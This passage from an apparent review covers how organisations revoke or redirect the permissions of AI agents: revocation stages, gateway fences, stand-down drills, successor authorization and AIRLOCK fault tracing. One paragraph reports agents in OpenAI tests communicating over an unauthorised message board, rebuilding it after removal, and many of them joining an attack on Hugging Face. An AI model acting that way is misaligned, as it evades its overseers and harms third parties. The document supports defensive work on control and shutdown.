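A company might also assume that a revocation has worked because the records of its delivery look normal. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** A message about it enters the delivery queue.
- **C2:** The receiving system acknowledges the message.
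- **C3:** The receiving system stores it permanently.
- **C4:** Every gateway that controls access to a tool starts refusing the revoked permission.
- **C5:** No forbidden effect takes place during a fixed observation period.

They count a revocation as complete only if there is evidence for C0, C4 and C5. For C5, the evidence has to come from the systems where the effects would appear, because a gateway's own report could be wrong.

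The researchers tested this on 16 cloud machines with eight gateways. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four of the gateways. When the researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so everything looked normal up to C3. But 112 of 225 calls went through and changed a file or a database, compared with none when the connection was working.

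The proportion, almost 50%, results from the experiment's design, since those four gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls, and isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that half the system can fail to act on a revocation even when the delivery record is perfect. In a later test, an agent used gpt-4.1-mini to choose its own calls. With the connection blocked, the gateways let through 344 calls after the revocation, and 145 of them changed something. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 later calls.

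Watching for effects can miss scheduled jobs that don't run during the observation period. If the company watches from 11:05 to 11:35, it will see no purchases of part A even if the hourly job is still active. A period that includes 12:00 would reveal that job, but no practical period would reveal one scheduled for next month. The fences are more useful here because they are meant to refuse work whenever it arrives. Watching for effects can then help check whether the fences work.

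Homeland Security Newswire's opinion article *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes testing whether agents stop when told to before they are deployed. In a "stand-down drill", an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. The article recommends drills with agents working as a team because, in OpenAI's security tests in July 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board.

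*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first intervention, which halted the experiments and wiped the software repository that held the message board, didn't end the problem. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents later joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents that built the second board were new, not leftovers in the strict sense, so a drill that only checked whether the first agents had stopped might well have been successful. Before starting more agents, an organisation also has to find out why the earlier ones behaved as they did.

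### When the authority is still valid

The methods that check permissions assume that the company has withdrawn a permission. But at 11:00 it may want the purchasing agent to keep its permission to buy components for up to 10,000 euros and use it for part B instead of part A. A fence that checks this permission would still allow the noon purchase of part A. None of these papers tests a change of goal while the permission remains valid, so what follows is an attempt to adapt their methods.

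The most direct approach is to give each goal its own permission. At 11:00 the company would retire the permission to buy part A and issue one for part B. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the new permission could be a new version of the old one. The search for reliable metalworking firms could then move to the new version and continue, while the fences blocked the hourly job. But if the company words the new permission to cover "components" in general, buying part A is still within its limits, and the hourly job might qualify for the new version too.

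If the agent receives its new permission before the fences for the old one are in place, money can be spent on both goals at the same time. Putting the fences in place first prevents this, but the agent can't buy anything until the new permission arrives. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) deals with a similar problem in agents that rewrite their own software. The paper's system retires the old version of an agent and activates its successor in a single step, so the two versions can never act at the same time.

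The system in the second paper also prevents the successor from receiving a fresh copy of the budget. In the paper's example, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors. If each inherited the full permission, they could spend 200 between them, so the system divides the remaining budget instead. If the purchasing agent had a budget of 10,000 euros and had already spent 1,200 on part A, its successor would have 8,800 for part B. Subagents of the old version also lose their authority, even if they were offline when the change happened.

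This design seems to avoid the interval between withdrawal and fencing that the quiescence protocol allows, but it has to check every effect against the current state of a central ledger. That may be manageable for a company's own purchases, but harder for agents that work across several organisations. The tests again come mainly from the designers' own suite, although Zhu and Wang also connected the system to two publicly available self-modifying agents. The design has not been tested on a change of goal.

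Khan's gate is a simpler option because it refuses cancelled runs even if their authority is still valid. The company could cancel the run for part A and start a new one for part B. Typing the new instruction into the existing conversation wouldn't be enough, since the agent would presumably continue under the same run identifier. Starting again might lose useful work, and the gate would block the hourly job only if the job carried the old run's identifier.

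Leftover work may also be traceable through the information it has used. AIRLOCK, a system for containing faulty information after other agents have read it, records which agents read what and traces the fault forward to the actions it could influence. In one test, a planning agent gave a smart-home assistant a faulty schedule. When the alert came late, blocking the schedule at its source made no difference, and 13 more faulty commands reached a lamp. Stopping the whole team prevented these commands but also ended the assistant's other work. AIRLOCK prevented them while a separate automation agent carried on normally.

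Across the test workflows, only 1 of 76 preventable effects was already queued when the alert came, so cancelling the queue would have prevented almost none of them. The others would come from work that had not yet run. AIRLOCK first blocks a wide area, waits until every site has confirmed the block, and then lifts the restrictions it doesn't need. Waiting for confirmation matters because a command to the busiest site sometimes took more than two seconds to arrive. The tests used a physical smart home as well as simulations, so they are closer to real use than Zhu and Wang's file entries, but they concern faulty information rather than superseded goals.

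To redirect the work, the company could treat the 9:00 instruction as the fault and trace everything that depended on it. This should find the supplier searches and the hourly job without anyone withdrawing a permission, but it would probably find too much. In the smart-home test, the faulty schedule affected every later reply in the assistant's conversation through its shared memory. The purchasing agent's conversation also contains the 9:00 instruction, so by the same rule its purchases of part B would look suspect. The company could avoid this by starting the trace from the briefs the agent sent to its subagents, or by giving the new goal to an agent with a fresh conversation.

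A fence at the payment gateway could distinguish orders for part A from orders for part B by checking the part number. Many changes of goal don't show up in the order this way. Suppose the company first tells the agent to buy part A as cheaply as possible, then at 11:00 tells it to buy part A as quickly as possible. An order from an old subagent may look exactly like an order from a new one. The gateway could tell them apart only if each order carried a reliable record of the instruction behind it, and a subagent that adapted to the new goal would need a new record before it could buy anything.
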